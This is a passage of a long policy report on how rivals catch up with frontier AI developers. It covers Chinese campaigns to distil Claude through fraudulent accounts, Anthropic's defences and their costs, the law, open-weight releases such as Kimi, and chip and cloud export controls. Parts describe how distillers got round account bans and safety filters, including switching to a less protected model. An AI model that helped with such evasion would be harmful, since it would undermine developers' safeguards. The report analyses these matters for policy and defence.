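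Outsiders can't check these counts because only Anthropic has the records. The scale given in the agencies' advisory, billions of tokens over millions of requests, is too vague to confirm them. Large counts also support the argument Anthropic made in February, that Chinese developers' fast progress depends in significant part on American models and so doesn't prove that chip export controls have failed.

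People with inside knowledge disagree about how much the campaigns achieved. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters, in The Straits Times).

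ByteDance, which says it forgoes distillation, offers a little evidence of the effect of doing without it. According to Hindustan Times, its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, and acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind. He argued that distillation could keep closing the gap but would rarely let a company overtake the leader. ByteDance has other large sources of revenue, so it can tolerate weaker models for a while. Its lag could also have other causes, and a founder might prefer to attribute it to a principled choice.

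### China's replies and the open use of American models

The Chinese Embassy in Washington called the White House's April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The Commerce Ministry later rejected the American claims as "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). In private, at a July meeting in Chengdu, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique, but that they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no concrete commitments.

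The companies have said less. DeepSeek's earlier denial that it had trained on OpenAI's examples concerned R1, an older model. In October, Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's account of GLM-5.3, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. In November, Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' questions about distillation.

Those questions came from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found a practice that many Chinese researchers describe openly:

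- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had GPT-4o mini translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.
- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.
- In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, then trained a smaller model to produce such plans.

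These projects are smaller and less secretive than the campaigns Anthropic describes. At its reported peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, Alibaba's traffic to Claude would have matched the size of the whole Shanghai data set about every five minutes. But the documents make it harder to argue that Chinese developers see training on the outputs of American models as shameful. They also weaken the idea that Beijing ordered the campaigns. Government policies encourage distillation to get cheap models into factories, but Reuters found none directing companies to distil American models.

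Chinese developers seem unsure where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection of its outputs begins. In recent months some have asked their industry regulator to explain the difference, according to one person familiar with the discussions.

### How the leaders defend their models

A developer can make its outputs less useful for training, or make it harder for a distiller to collect them. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from the start. Google showed users Gemini's reasoning traces at first but later hid them, and Lambert thinks distillation was probably the reason. Anthropic gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning and encrypts the full version.

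Anthropic has since tightened its limits on moving that encrypted reasoning between conversations, models and accounts. Its main new restriction, preserved thinking, limits what customers can change in the earlier part of a conversation. For several recent models it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, where Anthropic sees the most abuse, but for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it covers every API account.

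Other defences concern who is asking:

- *Detecting coordinated accounts.* One request for a careful piece of data analysis looks ordinary. Tens of thousands of near-identical ones, from hundreds of accounts with shared payment methods and timing, do not. Anthropic tries to trace such accounts to one organisation and ban them together.
- *Identity checks.* If an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, Anthropic can require its owner to prove who they are.
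- *Filtering requests.* Classifiers, which are models trained to sort requests, block those that seem designed to extract reasoning.
- *Charging for refusals.* Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some of the requests it blocks, so a distiller has to pay for failed attempts.

In a post on 12 October, Anthropic claimed that these measures had cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted by 90 to 99%. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began.

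KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that this is Anthropic's own measurement, not an independent audit, and that it covers only reasoning extracted on Anthropic's platform. Distillers can still train on Claude's final answers, which remain useful without the full reasoning.

A 99% cut in data also needn't cut the benefit by 99%. One per cent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be about 1.5 million, almost twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its R1 students. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. But a developer that wants examples of newer and rarer skills would lose a lot if it could collect only a hundredth as many.

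Distillers can also switch to a less protected model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to use Claude Fable to improve GLM-5.3's cyber skills. After Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, Zhipu turned to the top model of another American developer and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. GLM-5.3 still became the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI. One developer's defences may therefore do little to protect the American lead unless its rivals have similar ones.

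### What the defences cost

Anthropic may be giving up about 5 to 7% of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times. The company said in its October post that it had turned away trillions of tokens of traffic, The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reported. Distillers probably didn't account for all of that traffic. Resellers mix distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers, so closing a reseller's accounts also cuts off people who only wanted to use Claude.

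The defences also affect legitimate customers. Some developers have had to rewrite software that the new restrictions broke. Anthropic says its filters wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, but a company that sends a million requests could still lose up to 1,000 of them and be charged for some. When distillation is rare, many of the requests that such a filter blocks can be harmless. If one request in 1,000 comes from a distiller and the filter catches every one, up to half the requests it blocks will be harmless.

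Anthropic doesn't know how long the protections will last. It found far larger campaigns in the months after it announced its first defences in February, which gives some reason for doubt, though better detection may explain some of the increase.

Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to stop distillation completely while developers sell API access to their best models. They could instead offer those models only inside their own products, where they have more control over what customers see. He doesn't expect any leading developer to give up its API soon. Anthropic has not released its Mythos models to the general public, and in September it said it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

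### What the law covers

Distillation is not illegal in itself. The clearest rules are in the developers' terms of service. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training a competing system without permission. Breaking these terms is a breach of contract. American academics and open-model developers used to worry about similar clauses, but Lambert says the worry faded during 2024 and that nobody has taken action against the smaller developers. A contract claim would be harder to pursue against a company in China that used accounts in false names.

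Copyright gives developers very little protection against distillation. American law protects only works with a human author, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) a federal appeals court confirmed that a machine can't be an author, so an answer that Claude writes by itself may have no copyright. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms also generally give the customer whatever rights exist in the output.

A trade secret claim is more plausible but untested. Just Security notes that the law is unsettled on whether outputs collected at scale can be trade secrets. It is hard to argue that answers sold to millions of customers are secret. Hidden reasoning is a better candidate, because the developer takes steps to protect it and obtaining it through false identities could count as improper means. Encrypting the reasoning might therefore strengthen the developer's legal case as well as make distillation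 harder.

Prosecutors could also use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids unauthorised access to computers. Just Security says it may be a more direct fit because the accounts were fraudulent. However, American courts can't easily reach defendants in China.

That leaves sanctions, which don't require a trial. In a post on 23 July, the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that sanctions and the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology, would be "on the table" when covert distillation became theft of intellectual property. The Commerce Department has had Zhipu on the list since January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and Zhipu evidently went on distilling. When Reuters asked about distillation on 17 November, the department was still referring to earlier statements such as Bessent's.

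Just Security argues that the US government should first add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, then stop American cloud companies from renting them computers for training, and block all dealings with them only if they keep copying models. It says account bans don't change a company's incentives, because a company that succeeds in copying a model suffers no real penalty. But it acknowledges that Chinese companies on the list have set up new subsidiaries within weeks, and that Beijing could retaliate by restricting exports of minerals that American industry needs.

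Sanctions would also need public support, and many people had little sympathy for Anthropic. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a sceptical reaction to the company's February accusations. Critics pointed out that Anthropic had agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. It also faced a lawsuit over collecting text from Reddit. Hindustan Times reports that few Chinese researchers think it wrong to train on American models, since those models learned from text their developers took freely from the internet.

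The critics have a strong point about training itself. In the authors' case against Anthropic, the judge ruled that training a model on books was fair use, so copyright law allowed it without permission. If a developer may learn from an author's book, it is hard to explain why a rival may not learn from the developer's model. Anthropic can reply that it accepts distillation as a legitimate method and objects to the fraudulent accounts. But the authors' case, which Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle, was also about how a company had obtained its training data.

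## What open-weight releases give to rivals

Moonshot lets anyone download Kimi's weights, so rivals get the model itself as well as every answer they could have collected for distillation. Anthropic, by contrast, bans thousands of accounts to stop rivals from collecting Claude's answers.

### What a download adds to paid access

Customers of a closed model send in text and get text back. A rival that downloads a model's weights also gets:

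- *A base to train further.* The rival can change any of the model's numbers by any method and keep the result. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning too, but they choose the methods and hold on to the weights.
- *Full output probabilities.* At each step, Kimi K2.5 assigns a probability to every one of about 160,000 tokens, and a rival can train a student on all of them.
- *A visible architecture.* A configuration file gives the number and size of the model's layers, and the code for running the model shows how they connect.
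- *Permanence.* The developer can't withdraw the model, alter it or close the rival's account.

The architecture is useful even to a rival that doesn't want the weights. Moonshot closely followed the design of DeepSeek V3 when it built Kimi K2, its July 2025 model. Semafor's *Chinese AI startup’s low-cost model challenges US competitors* (2025) presented K2 as proof that DeepSeek's success was no fluke. Both models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, work on each token. Moonshot trained its own weights from scratch, raised the number of experts in a layer from 256 to 384, and halved the number of attention heads. It could focus its experiments on such changes because DeepSeek had already shown that the rest of the design worked in a very large model.

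*MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) points out that open-weight developers usually keep back their training data, the software that prepares it and their training code. They seldom publish their failed experiments either. A follower that downloads the weights therefore gets only one generation of model, and needs its own data and methods to build the next one, or must wait for another release. Ai2 is a rare exception, since it publishes the data and code for its Olmo models as well as the weights.

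The follower also needs chips to run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to scaling01. At four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, so storing them requires 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Processing text requires additional memory.

### From the Llama leak to Kimi K3

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. A week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing them.

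Others built on LLaMA within weeks. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that could run the smallest version on a laptop. Three days later a Stanford group released Alpaca, made by training that version on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. The training took three hours on eight chips. That is 24 chip-hours, compared with the roughly 82,000 Meta had used to train the original. By the end of the month, researchers from Berkeley and other universities had made another chatbot, Vicuna, from 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. They estimated that training it cost about $300.

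OpenAI launched GPT-4 the day after Alpaca appeared, and open-weight developers needed about 14 months to match it. The LLaMA leak gave thousands of people a passable chatbot to study and modify, but it did little to shorten OpenAI's lead.

Meta released the next versions on purpose. Llama 2 was still far from the frontier in July 2023. On a composite of four tests, Cloutier and colleagues gave its largest version 39.9 points and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the cheaper model behind ChatGPT, 75.7. A year later Llama 3.1-405B scored 86, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which DeepSeek V3 roughly matched that December. (On the ECI, Llama 3.1-405B was already level with the best closed model.) Over the same period, developers relaxed the terms on which rivals could use their weights:

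| Release | What rivals could do with it |
|---|---|
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Use it commercially if they had no more than 700 million monthly users, but not use it or its outputs to improve other language models |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Train other models on its outputs, if they put "Llama" in the new model's name; the 700 million limit remained |
| Qwen2.5, September 2024 | Almost anything, for most sizes |
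| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Almost anything, with distillation expressly allowed |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss, August 2025 | Almost anything |

The two gpt-oss models were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI said the larger one was close to its o4-mini in reasoning, then launched the much stronger GPT-5 two days later.

Chinese developers have produced most of the leading open-weight models since R1. Kimi K3 was by far the largest when Moonshot announced it in July 2026. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

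Lambert (2026) recalls in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that researchers in both China and the United States used to work with Llama, whereas the default is now Qwen. Four of the six models DeepSeek distilled from R1 started from Qwen, as did the *DAPO* model. A researcher testing a new training method on Qwen can therefore compare it with many earlier results from the same starting point.

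Downloads show the same shift. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, found that models from Chinese developers received about 17% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025, and those from American developers about 16%. Stanford HAI found that 63% of the new derivative models posted there that September were based on Chinese models. One company's servers may download the same file thousands of times, so downloads don't measure the number of users. Lambert calls the figures very noisy, but finds that nearly every other measure of adoption correlates with them.

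### How Cursor built on Kimi

The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) explains that Cursor, a San Francisco company that makes coding software, competes with Anthropic and OpenAI but also depends on their models. In March 2026 it launched a cheaper model of its own, Composer 2. Cursor didn't name the base model in its launch post. A user noticed Kimi's name in a screenshot the same day, and Cursor confirmed that the base was Kimi K2.5.

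The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes what the company did with it:

1. *Choose the base.* Cursor tested candidates on their knowledge of coding, their ability to keep track of a program's state, and how well they predicted its own code.
2. *Continue the pre-training.* It trained Kimi K2.5 on a large collection of text, mostly code, and extended the length of input the model could handle.
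3. *Apply reinforcement learning.* It had the model attempt coding tasks in a close copy of Cursor's own product, and rewarded good solutions. The algorithm was a variant of DeepSeek's GRPO.

Cursor ran small trials on one of Alibaba's Qwen models to see whether more of the second step would improve results in the third. Work by three Chinese companies therefore went into an American product.

Cursor's Lee Robinson wrote that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base, according to *Cursor Admits New AI Coding Model Is Built on Moonshot's Kimi* (2026). Moonshot had trained the base on roughly 30 trillion tokens, and it uses 32 billion parameters for each one. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that comes to

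$$6 \times (32\times10^{9}) \times (30\times10^{12}) \approx 5.8\times10^{24}$$

operations. If that was a quarter of the total, Cursor spent about three times as much itself, or 1.7 × 10²⁵. Its saving was larger than a quarter suggests, because it also avoided collecting 30 trillion tokens and repeating the experiments behind Moonshot's design.

Composer 2 scored 61.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, up from 47.9% for the previous Composer, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. On Cursor's private benchmark, it scored 61.3%, between Claude Opus 4.6 at 58.2% and GPT-5.4 Thinking at 63.9%. Cursor based that benchmark on its own engineers' work and trained Composer for similar tasks, so this result is close to the best case for the model. It still shows that a company without a frontier model could come near the leaders in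 one valuable skill.

Composer 2.5, built on the same base, followed in May. *Model Drop* (2026) reports that Cursor's own training made up 85% of the model's total compute, which would be nearly six times what Moonshot had used to train the base. A company that builds on a rival's weights can evidently put more compute into a model than the rival did.

Moonshot also benefited from Cursor's use of Kimi. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, it said that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership. Moonshot's licence also requires products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display Kimi K2.5's name prominently, according to a user's post in the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*. One of Cursor's founders said it had been a mistake not to mention Kimi from the start.

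### Others who build on rivals' weights

Global Times' *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* reports that the legal AI company Harvey built its first in-house model, Tenet, on Kimi K3. Global Times is a Chinese state-run newspaper with an interest in such stories, but it also cites an August 2026 report by Hugging Face. That report found that some of the year's American models with over 100 billion parameters, such as Thinking Machines' Inkling, with 952 billion, were built on Chinese models or used other material from Chinese developers. American developers had few large domestic alternatives. In five of the seven months the report covered, no American open-weight release reached 130 billion parameters, while the largest Chinese one each month had at least 754 billion.

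Companies don't always disclose which model they built on. In March, Rakuten launched what was then Japan's largest model, with some government funding. Its configuration files showed that it was built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Singapore's main national model uses Qwen. Closed products have no public configuration files, so more companies may, like Cursor, have built on open models without anyone noticing.

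Rich developers can benefit too. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Meta was using Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss to help train a new model.

### Raising the floor and shortening the lead

Open weights raise the level of AI available to anyone with suitable hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the performance of frontier models from a year or less earlier. This does not establish whether open weights also shorten the leader's lead.

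Suppose the leader scores 160 on the ECI, the best open-weight developer 152 and a third company 140. If the third company downloads the open-weight model, its gap to the leader falls from 20 points to 8 in a day. But the leader is still 8 points ahead of its nearest rival. That lead shrinks only if someone improves the downloaded model faster than the leader advances, or if the open-weight developer speeds up by learning from others' improvements to its model.

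How much an open-weight release helps rivals depends heavily on how close the model is to the frontier. LLaMA was too far behind GPT-4 to threaten OpenAI. Llama 3.1-405B was close to the best closed models when Meta released it, so anyone who could run it was not far behind until OpenAI's next advance two months later. GPT-oss brought outsiders only to a level that OpenAI was about to far surpass.

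Open weights can also speed up followers that are already close to the leaders. Lambert thinks Chinese developers benefit greatly from building on each other's work, because shared methods let them settle on good designs sooner. He contrasts this with Silicon Valley, where researchers trade technical secrets with friends after work. The leaders can study the same releases, but they learn less from a model weaker than their own.

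If these effects were very strong, more than three years of releases should have clearly reduced the lag, but Lambert wrote in February 2026 that the gap was holding at about six months. He expected the best open models to keep trailing by six to nine months. Yet he was surprised that the gap hadn't grown, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have vastly more resources. Open weights may be one reason it didn't, along with distillation and the other channels, but nobody has separated their effects.

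Cheap open-weight models could also shorten a lead by taking revenue that the leader would have spent on compute. Mozilla's technology chief now uses Kimi K3 for many everyday tasks, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it was switching to Chinese models to cut costs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026). By August 2026 Fireworks alone was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, which Cloutier and colleagues put at twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. But in the same article they estimated Anthropic's annualised revenue at over $65 billion. Customers were evidently still willing to pay for the strongest models, so any lost revenue had not yet stopped the leaders from growing.

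### Why companies release weights or keep them

A company that sells access to its model loses customers if anyone can host the same model more cheaply. Releasing weights makes more sense for a company that earns its money elsewhere. Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models and sells the chips that run them. Meta sells advertising, and Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models would keep it from depending on a rival's closed system, as it had on Apple's rules for phone apps.

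Releasing weights also helps a newcomer enter the market. A foreign bank that would never send its documents to a Chinese company's servers may be willing to run that company's model on its own servers. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) gives a further reason for Moonshot to publish weights. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, the company stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity. By publishing the weights, it could let other companies serve the model on their chips. A follower short of compute therefore couldn't have earned some of the revenue it gives up by releasing weights.

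These reasons weaken as a company approaches the frontier or has more to sell. After Llama 4, Meta moved to a new model family, whose first model, Muse Spark, was closed at launch in April 2026. Four months later, Meta released the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer. Meta can thus charge for Muse Spark while outside developers get used to its software through Muse Glimmer.

Alibaba has made a similar change. It launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November only through its API, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), although Qwen had been among the world's most downloaded model families. Commercial motives could explain this, but so could a new proposal from the Chinese government.

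### Whether governments could stop releases

A government can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. It could stop future releases by companies in its jurisdiction, because few developers can train a model near the frontier and officials know who they are. Developers in other countries could still publish their weights.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them related to AI. Developers would need a licence to export the weights or core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

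- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten in overall performance, a specialised skill, usage or some other respect.

No released Chinese model is thought to meet the first condition. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, meet the second condition. The third condition is so broad that it could cover almost any model a foreign rival would want to build on.

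China's proposed AI export controls would exempt technology that is already public, which gives developers a reason to publish before the rules become final. They also would not restrict access through APIs, websites and apps, according to Shivam (2026) in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. So Chinese companies could keep selling access to foreigners while the government controlled who got the weights.

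Companies have had to register exports of these technologies since the day of the announcement. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that, within a week, an account linked to state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. Baidu published a model's weights in November. So Beijing hasn't stopped releases, but it has created a way to stop them. Thorbecke reads the proposal similarly in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*.

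In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that the Chinese government had not yet decided how to balance these goals.

Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot weakened the offensive cyber skills of their latest models before releasing them. If governments accept that approach, rivals could keep downloading strong general models that lack a few dangerous skills. Rivals might also restore those skills, since anyone with the weights can train the models further.

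The United States has mostly restricted the use of Chinese models. On 19 October the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and outside services that use its models, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). The order doesn't apply to private companies such as Cursor. Officials had earlier considered requiring American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee security and accept liability for breaches. In July, about 200 smaller technology companies argued that restrictions would weaken American start-ups without stopping the models from spreading, according to The Week's *AI: China's 'open-weight' models might be the future* (2026).

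Washington has shown more interest in controlling closed American models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two AI models, according to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre. By early July the department had lifted an export control order on Anthropic's core models, according to a later issue. The government can enforce such an order through the company that runs the model, but no single company runs every copy of an open-weight model. An earlier American rule, which the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025, would have required licences to export the most advanced closed weights but exempted published ones. A ban on publishing weights could also face a constitutional challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, though weights may not count as speech in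 the same way.

If China stopped open-weight releases near the frontier, leading American developers would face less competition from cheap models, and companies like Cursor would lose the best free models they build on. A strict export rule would also make it harder for Moonshot to learn from DeepSeek, because weights posted for one Chinese rival are hard to keep from foreigners.

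## How common chip, cloud and software suppliers level or divide developers

OpenAI and xAI could keep all their techniques secret from each other and still build similar models, because they buy the same chips, use much of the same software and hire the same kinds of contractors to write training data. When a supplier improves its product, all its customers benefit. But suppliers choose which customers get the product first, and governments can bar some developers from getting it.

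### From lithography to the cloud

An advanced AI chip begins with lithography, which uses light to print circuits on a silicon wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints the finest patterns. It sold 44 of them in 2024, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China.

TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make the chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design. Each processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside it that supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Cloud companies install the finished chips in data centres and rent them out.

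| Stage | Main suppliers | Share, second quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% |
| Contract chipmaking, by revenue | TSMC | 70% |
| High-bandwidth memory, by shipments | SK Hynix, Micron, Samsung | 62%, 21%, 17% |
| Cloud infrastructure, by revenue | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 30%, 20%, 13% |

The chipmaking, memory and cloud figures come from the research firms TrendForce, Counterpoint and Synergy. The 70% figure for TSMC includes older kinds of chip, so its share of AI chips is higher. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provided about 60% of the world's AI computing power in early 2026. Google's own chips were the largest alternative.

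### Shared software and shared contractors

Nvidia's customers also get its software platform, CUDA. Exame's *DeepSeek ajuda Huawei a desenhar chips* (2026) describes it as a collection of compilers, calculation libraries and testing tools that saves developers from building everything themselves. Most researchers write their models in PyTorch, which Meta created and handed to the Linux Foundation in 2022.

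Free inference engines, which run finished models for users, spread efficiency gains further. In 2023 a Berkeley team released vLLM, which stores a model's working memory in small blocks to waste less of it. In the team's tests, vLLM handled two to four times as many requests as earlier systems without making users wait longer. A small company could get that gain by installing the software.

Data contractors can pass some of one developer's private know-how to another. Companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write problems and grade models' answers, and they sell to several developers at once. Even if a contractor never resells a customer's data, it learns which skills that customer is paying to improve, how to write good instructions for the work, and which experts do it well. It can use all of this on the next customer's project. In June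 2025 Business Insider found that Scale had kept instructions for confidential Google, Meta and xAI projects in online documents that anyone with the link could open.

When Meta hired Scale's chief executive that month, it also paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company. Google had reportedly planned to spend about $200 million with Scale that year, but it prepared to leave, and OpenAI wound down its work with the company. Both had used Scale while it worked for their rivals, but they objected to a rival owning nearly half of it. The work moved to other contractors that served several developers, so rivals still shared suppliers after Meta's purchase.

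### Why suppliers serve rivals

xAI started years after OpenAI and Google had begun training large language models. In 2024 it bought 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the same model its competitors were using, and by its own account had them running in 122 days. It didn't need to design a chip or wait for a competitor to share one.

Nvidia has good reason to want more customers like xAI. In the quarter to July 2025, two direct customers provided 39% of its revenue. The largest cloud companies also design their own chips, so Nvidia would have less bargaining power if they were its only buyers.

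The cloud companies build models too, yet they sell computing power to the developers they compete with, and often invest in them:

| Date | Supplier and customer | Deal |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Google and Anthropic | Up to one million of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, worth tens of billions of dollars |
| November 2025 | Amazon and OpenAI | $38 billion of cloud services over seven years |
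| November 2025 | Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic | Anthropic to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft; Microsoft to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion |
| April 2026 | Google, Broadcom and Anthropic | Several gigawatts of newer TPUs, starting in 2027 |

Google's TPUs could have given Gemini an advantage that no rival could buy. Google gave up some of that advantage by selling TPUs to Anthropic, but it earns money from the chips and, as a part owner of Anthropic, also gains when customers prefer Claude. Amazon is in a similar position because it is a large investor in Anthropic and also hosts OpenAI.

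These deals can also expose technical information. In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They warned that the cloud companies might gain access to sensitive technical and business information that other developers couldn't get.

Common suppliers give developers equally good tools in unequal amounts. Epoch AI points out that if two companies benefit equally from the same trick, a tenfold difference in compute remains tenfold. In the leader–follower equation, a new chip that makes both companies' research 50% faster leaves the lag at 6 months but widens the capability gap from 6 units to 9. If only the leader gets the chip, the lag rises to 6.5 months.

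### Who gets chips in a shortage

When chips are scarce, a supplier can favour customers who order early, pay in advance or commit to large volumes for years, which helps rich developers most. The same happens further up the supply chain, where Nvidia is itself a customer. Morgan Stanley estimated that Nvidia would take about 60% of the world's 2026 capacity for the kind of packaging that joins AI processors to their memory. Google and Amazon design their own chips but need the same packaging and memory, so they avoid waiting for Nvidia's chips but still have to wait for TSMC.

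OpenAI has tried to secure supplies even earlier in the chain. In October 2025 it signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for up to 900,000 wafers of memory a month, which press reports put at as much as 40% of world output. The letters don't oblige anyone to buy, and OpenAI wanted the memory for its own data centres. But an order of that size could leave its competitors paying more or waiting longer.

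### The compute gap

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI outspent them by even more. OpenAI says its computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025.

China's largest technology companies have much more money than MiniMax or Zhipu, but they too spend less than the American leaders. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, or about $4.2 billion. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, three years earlier. (Tencent also buys Chinese chips, so its total is higher.)

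In an April 2026 essay, Epoch AI guessed that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers had not changed much, which would help explain why the Chinese lag hadn't either. The gap in compute for single training runs had grown, though not dramatically. Epoch AI gave several reasons to expect a wider gap over the next two to three years. American companies were building data centres that would each cost tens of billions of dollars, while export controls and weak domestic chip production held Chinese developers back. Companies with more compute could also run more AI systems to speed up their research. Chinese developers could still get compute by smuggling chips or renting them abroad, though the American government moved against renting in November 2026.

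### How renting became the way round export controls

American export controls have restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which made it harder for Chinese companies to build substitutes.

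Enforcement has been patchy. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The US government has also allowed some sales. A rule published in the Federal Register lets companies apply to sell certain chips to China if shipments there stay below 50% of the volume sold for use in the United States. The seller must also show that the sales won't divert manufacturing capacity from American customers.

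Renting was easier than smuggling and appeared to be legal. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, as data centres there sold computing time to Chinese companies. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. It also reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American companies can't export to China, to develop their latest models.

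### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The bureau filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre, in any country, now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide those companies with a "significant volume" of computing power. A data centre that starts serving such customers later also needs one. Officials will consider each application on its merits.

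A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who will use them, because of the risk of smuggling. American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, with an exception for approved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

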